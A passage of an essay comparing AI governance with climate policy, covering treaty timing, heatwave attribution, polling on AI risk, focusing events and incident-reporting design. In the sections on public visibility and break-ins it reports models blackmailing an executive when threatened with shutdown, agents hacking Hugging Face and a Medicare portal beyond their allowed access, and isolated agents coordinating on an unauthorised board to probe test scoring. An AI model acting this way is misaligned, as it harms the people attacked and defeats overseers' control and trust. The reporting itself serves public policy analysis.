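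The co-chairs published an 18-page summary two months later. The next co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas when the Dialogue meets again in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). At the faster rate, there would be two and a half doublings in the ten months between the two meetings.

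### Whether talks should begin before scientists agree

Perlo argues that AI negotiators need not wait for scientists to agree, because climate talks began years before the strong consensus that he dates to 2001. The IPCC's reports support his chronology. In 1990 its scientists did not expect to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. In 1995 they saw a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2001 they judged that people had likely caused most of the recent warming. They did not call the human influence unequivocal until 2021.

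But these reports are about how much warming people had already caused. The 1990 report stated with certainty that human emissions were increasing greenhouse gases in the air and that this would warm the planet. So governments began negotiating when scientists agreed on the mechanism but still disagreed on how much warming it would cause and when. AI researchers disagree on the mechanism. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such claims "complete B.S.", as Perlo records.

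The 1992 climate convention gave governments a secretariat, regular conferences and a duty to report their emissions, but binding targets came only later, with the Kyoto Protocol. The convention is therefore a good precedent for early work on AI incident reports, common tests and evaluators, but a poor one for an early cap.

### Steve Newman's case for patience

Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the company whose product became Google Docs, draws the opposite lesson about time. In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, 2023), he advises campaigners to "play a long game". In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they do now, and the public would not have accepted laws requiring clean technology. Activists, scientists and policy groups kept working anyway. When the US Congress was ready to act in 2022, groups that had spent years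 designing policies and getting to know politicians supplied much of the detail of the Inflation Reduction Act, which committed hundreds of billions of dollars to clean energy.

Newman concluded that people worried about AI should build organisations and relationships first, even before they know which policies they want. Small successes would help, such as a law requiring watermarks once a robust method exists. He thought there was time for this because he expected the disruption of the next few years to resemble problems societies already knew how to handle. He conceded that AI might move much faster than climate change, in which case safety work would have to speed up or regulation would have to slow AI down.

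UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the panel published its report (UN News, 2026). The Ethics Centre contrasts forty years of climate institutions with the handful of underfunded national institutes that work on the risk of losing control of AI. That contrast supports acting soon, but also Newman's view that the organisations are what's missing.

Newman's advice on organisations has held up well. METR was able to place a team inside Anthropic about a month after the company promised to admit embedded evaluators because it had spent years hiring and training evaluators. His main example, the Inflation Reduction Act, has held up less well, since Congress cut short many of its tax credits in July 2025, less than three years after creating them.

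Patience also helped with climate change because clean technology became cheaper over time. Even Christiana Figueres, the UN's former climate chief, now thinks that economics rather than diplomacy drives climate progress, according to Prospect. Time is less helpful with AI because better training methods make a given dangerous capability cheaper to develop every year. Some safeguards are getting cheaper too, but nobody has shown that their costs are falling as fast.

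Newman and Perlo could probably agree on much of the work for 2027, since drafting treaty clauses requires organisations with staff who can do it. They would be more likely to disagree over whether governments should start negotiating strict limits now. Perlo's case would be stronger if METR built longer tasks and found the horizon still doubling about every four months, if dangerous capabilities kept appearing between annual meetings, or if an AI system did irreversible damage. Newman's would be stronger if doubling times lengthened for a year or more, if incidents stayed small enough to repair, or if governments had to repeal early rules that targeted the wrong thing.

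Current evidence on pace favours Perlo, especially METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. But the governments that met in Geneva had not yet agreed on what they would be trying to limit, which favours Newman on readiness.

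## How visible the harm is to the public

Perlo wants officials to have treaty clauses ready for when a severe AI risk becomes concrete, which assumes that people will notice when it does. Climate change seems easier to notice than AI risk. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, writes that climate change has a "legibility" that AI lacks, because thermometers, satellites and ice cores record the changing climate.

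That is true for scientists, but the public can't see greenhouse gases either. Carbon dioxide has no colour or smell, and average temperatures rise too slowly for anyone to feel. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) describes a Florida study in which residents could not detect how local temperatures had changed over five years. People do notice floods and heatwaves, but these also happened before anyone burned coal, so scientists had to work out which ones had been made worse by emissions.

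### How scientists connect a heatwave to emissions

They do this through extreme event attribution, which compares the chance of an event in today's climate with its chance in a cooler one:

probability ratio = chance today ÷ chance in the cooler climate

A typical study has four steps:

1. The researchers define the event, for example the three hottest days over a particular region.
2. They fit a statistical curve to decades of weather records, letting it shift as the planet warms, and read off how rare the event is now.
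3. They shift the curve back to an earlier, cooler climate and read off how rare the same event would have been then.
4. If they have time, they repeat the comparison in climate models, with and without the greenhouse gases that people have added.

A small shift in average temperature can greatly change the odds of extreme heat. Suppose summer temperatures follow a bell curve. A summer two standard deviations above the average comes about once in 44 years. If the average were one standard deviation lower, an equally hot summer would come about once in 740 years, so the shift makes it 17 times more likely. Real studies use curves designed for extremes, but the principle is the same.

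World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) analysed the heat that hit Western Europe in the second half of June 2026. Germany had its hottest night on record by a margin of two degrees, according to ClimaMeter (2026), which also studies extreme weather. The researchers looked at the three hottest days and nights over the worst-affected area and compared them with those of two famously hot years:

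| A similar June heatwave in... | Days | Nights |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 3.5°C cooler | About 2.4°C cooler |
| 2003 | About 2°C cooler; the 2026 heat was about 10 times less likely | About 1.3°C cooler; the 2026 heat was over 100 times less likely |

The temperatures of June 2026 would have been virtually impossible in June 1976. Nights have warmed less than days, but the odds of such hot nights have increased more than the odds of such hot days, probably because night temperatures vary less from year to year.

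These figures show that climate change made the heatwave hotter, not that it created the heatwave. Similar winds also carried hot air to Europe from the south in the mid-20th century, but that air was less hot. Attribution studies can therefore show a French voter how much worse climate change made the week, but not that the week would otherwise have been pleasant.

Even the deaths are hard to see, because doctors seldom record heat as a cause. Statisticians estimate the total later from how deaths rise with temperature. When the study came out during the heatwave, France had reported at least 40 deaths. For comparison, World Weather Attribution puts the total for Europe in the summer of 2022 at more than 60,000.

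Speed matters because public attention fades. *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004), the first major study of this kind, appeared 16 months after the event. Friederike Otto, a climatologist who helped found World Weather Attribution, now aims for an answer within two weeks, according to *Extreme event attribution*.

### Whether extreme weather changes people's minds

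Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on weather and opinions about climate change and found mixed evidence and mostly weak effects. In 27 of 32 papers, people who said they had experienced extreme weather tended to be more concerned about the climate. But the concern may come first, since people who already worry about warming are more likely to think they have experienced it.

Studies that used measured temperatures avoid this problem. They generally found that a hot spell had a small effect that soon faded. An analysis of 348,500 American survey responses from 1999 to 2017 found a small but robust link between a state's average temperature and worry about the climate. The few studies that tracked changes in opinion over time mostly found little or no effect.

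None of the 73 papers measured what people did. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) came closer by using the results of Californian ballot measures. Support for costly climate policies was 5 to 6 percentage points higher within five kilometres of a recent wildfire, but the effect had almost disappeared 15 kilometres away. There was hardly any effect in areas that voted Republican.

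European evidence is more encouraging. *Climate change experiences raise environmental concerns and promote Green voting* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that heat and dry spells increased environmental concern and votes for Green parties, though less in the Mediterranean and in poorer regions.

The most useful result for AI comes from *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries. Believing that climate change had made extreme weather worse predicted support for climate policies, but exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not. This is a correlation, and people who favour climate policy may be more willing to blame climate change for extreme weather. But it suggests that for people to support a policy, they need to accept an explanation of what caused the harm as well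 as experience it.

Politicians influence which explanations people accept. Van Boven argues in a review that people learn what their own side thinks from political leaders' cues, which can move them to support or oppose a climate policy however concerned they are about the climate. Political affiliation doesn't always have the same effect, though. In one study that Howe and colleagues reviewed, unusual temperatures affected only conservatives, while in another the effect appeared mainly among independents.

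### What the public can see of AI

The everyday effects of AI are easy to see, or at least to imagine. According to Gallup (2026), 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. People who live near a data centre can hear it. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that the loudest applause at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva was for a call to act on AI's effects on children.

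Visible harms tend to lead to rules that cover only those harms. London's smog of December 1952 killed thousands of people, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. The law reduced smoke but wasn't designed to limit carbon dioxide, which is invisible. Anger about data centres could similarly lead to limits on noise and water use but no requirement to test AI models.

The public learns of incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, only if someone detects and discloses them. Loss of control may have no public sign until it is too late, because a system with hidden aims could look just like one without them. For now, the public has to rely on experiments. Chatonsky describes one from 2025 in which Anthropic put sixteen models from different developers in a simulated company and threatened them with shutdown. Most tried to blackmail the executive responsible.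 Sceptics can dismiss such a test as contrived, which they can't do with a flooded street.

### How the public learned of two break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI agents caused harm outside the laboratory when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company knew at first what was happening.

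METR's investigation, published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

The breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, took much longer to come out. It happened in June but was discovered only in August, and the government learned of it in September.

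People notice a heatwave immediately but need scientists to explain its connection to emissions. Outsiders could not see the break-ins, but once these came to light, investigators could look for the cause in records of what the agents had done. Disclosure therefore matters more for AI than for weather, but it also lets the company that caused the harm influence the first account of it. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that a reassuring explanation of the Hugging Face attack soon followed, namely that it was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off.

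### Opinion before and after July 2026

Americans were already uneasy about AI before these incidents. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys, and all five found more negative views than positive. In the largest, which the Pew Research Center conducted among 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the first group was only about twice as large as the second.

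The best before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question is an imperfect test because the attack hardly affected most people's daily lives.

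A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked instead about AI's effect on society. The Straits Times reports that 39% of 1,277 adults saw a negative effect in the four days to 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points. Even a real increase could have causes other than more visible harm, since an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about extinction and 69% of respondents had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

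Pollsters get very different answers about the worst outcome depending on how they ask:

| Subject of the question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | US adults, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Risk of AI destroying humanity | Over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries, 13–15 September | 55–65% saw at least a moderate risk |
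| Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 2,545 US adults, 9–13 October | 33% saw a high risk |
| Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 3,008 registered US voters, 29 May–3 June | 27% thought it likely |

The first row comes from Quinnipiac. The second comes from a Politico poll reported in Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), and the third from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The last comes from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). People can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely, so the 73% does not necessarily mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, which is how Roser interprets it.

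### What people fear most

In the ABC poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems. Fewer saw a high risk of job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), or greater inequality (54%), and extinction ranked last among these risks. AI agents had recently carried out such break-ins, but without an earlier poll, nobody can say how much the break-ins contributed to concern about hacking.

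People also worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, by 52% to 33% in the September Quinnipiac poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found the same order. Older fears can still rank above AI. In an annual American survey of fears, reported in Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, corrupt officials came first in April, at 61%, and AI's effect on politics came third, at 52%.

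Voters who fear AI don't necessarily make it a priority. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter thought extinction was likely but left AI out, while only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. The poll was taken before the attack on Hugging Face, and AI may have become a higher priority since.

The parties have begun to diverge, as they did on climate. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump has called both climate change and warnings about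 AI a "hoax". If Van Boven's account of political cues applies to AI, the next incident may change fewer Republican minds than it would have in 2023.

Americans still agree on some points. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow party lines.

### Whether a disaster produces a law

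Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a risk. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines it narrowly as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm in one place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. When everyone learns at once, officials and companies have less chance to keep the story from spreading.

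The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 met all these conditions. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, and in August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which also required new tankers to have double hulls. The proposals already existed, and the spill made them harder to block. Birkland also found that disasters have more influence on policy when an organised group of experts and campaigners is ready to use them. The United States had such a group for earthquakes but largely lacked one for hurricanes.

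The attack on Hugging Face met most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, but the companies knew about it before the public did. The Medicare breach was a much weaker focusing event because the emergency was over by the time the government heard of it.

*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that a disaster is unlikely to do much by itself, citing Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022, neither of which led to change in proportion to the problem. It draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement, and ideas ready to replace what the crisis has discredited. Climate policy had the crises and ideas for years before school strikes, divestment campaigns and lawsuits added disruptive pressure. In one lawsuit, older Swiss women argued that heatwaves put them at particular risk, and in April 2024 the European Court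 of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland.

By this account, AI safety has plenty of proposals and has now had a crisis, but lacks a broad movement. The months after July mostly fit this account. Developers paused some work, six companies signed the White House Accord and 20 countries called for oversight, but none of this created a binding rule. The argument is harder to apply to the *Exxon Valdez* spill, where established environmental groups were enough without a new mass movement. A movement may be needed most when the remedy is expensive for everyone, as cutting emissions was, and less when one industry pays for it.

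The essay also argues that climate campaigners relied too much on facts and fear, which often made people feel helpless, and that appeals to personal concerns persuaded more people. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about AI taking jobs and only 27% about AI going rogue. Campaigners who follow this advice would start with work, children and local data centres. They would reach more people, but would then have to connect those concerns to testing frontier models to avoid repeating the experience of the Clean Air Act.

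### What incident reporting could add

Attribution turned separate disasters into evidence about a trend. Incident reports could do the same for AI if developers also reported how much their systems had been running:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ hours that agents worked

Suppose an older model's agents broke out of their restrictions twice in 4 million hours, and a newer model's agents did so six times in 3 million. The number of incidents has tripled, but the rate has quadrupled, from 0.5 to 2 per million hours. With only eight incidents, the difference could be luck. If the two models were equally safe, the newer one would account for at least six of the eight incidents about 7% of the time. Pooling reports from several developers would make the comparison more reliable, provided they all used the same definition of a break-out.

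What the public hears about also depends on how incidents are defined. Since January 2026, California's law on safety frameworks has required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Developers may not have to report an agent that breaks into a company without hurting anyone. Aviation reporting covers much more. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses and their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected many reports of problems that could have led to accidents but didn't.

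A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, the government could have learned of the breach in August instead of September, but nobody had noticed it between June and August. To notice it sooner, developers would have to keep complete records of what their agents do and have someone check those records while the agents are running. Even good records might not reveal a system that had learned to hide its behaviour, so incident reports can't replace tests for loss of control.

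World Weather Attribution could study the June heatwave within days because weather records are public and no oil company had to approve the work. An AI developer owns the records of its agents' actions. METR's findings came out about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A public investigator with a legal right to the developer's records could start as soon as an incident was reported.
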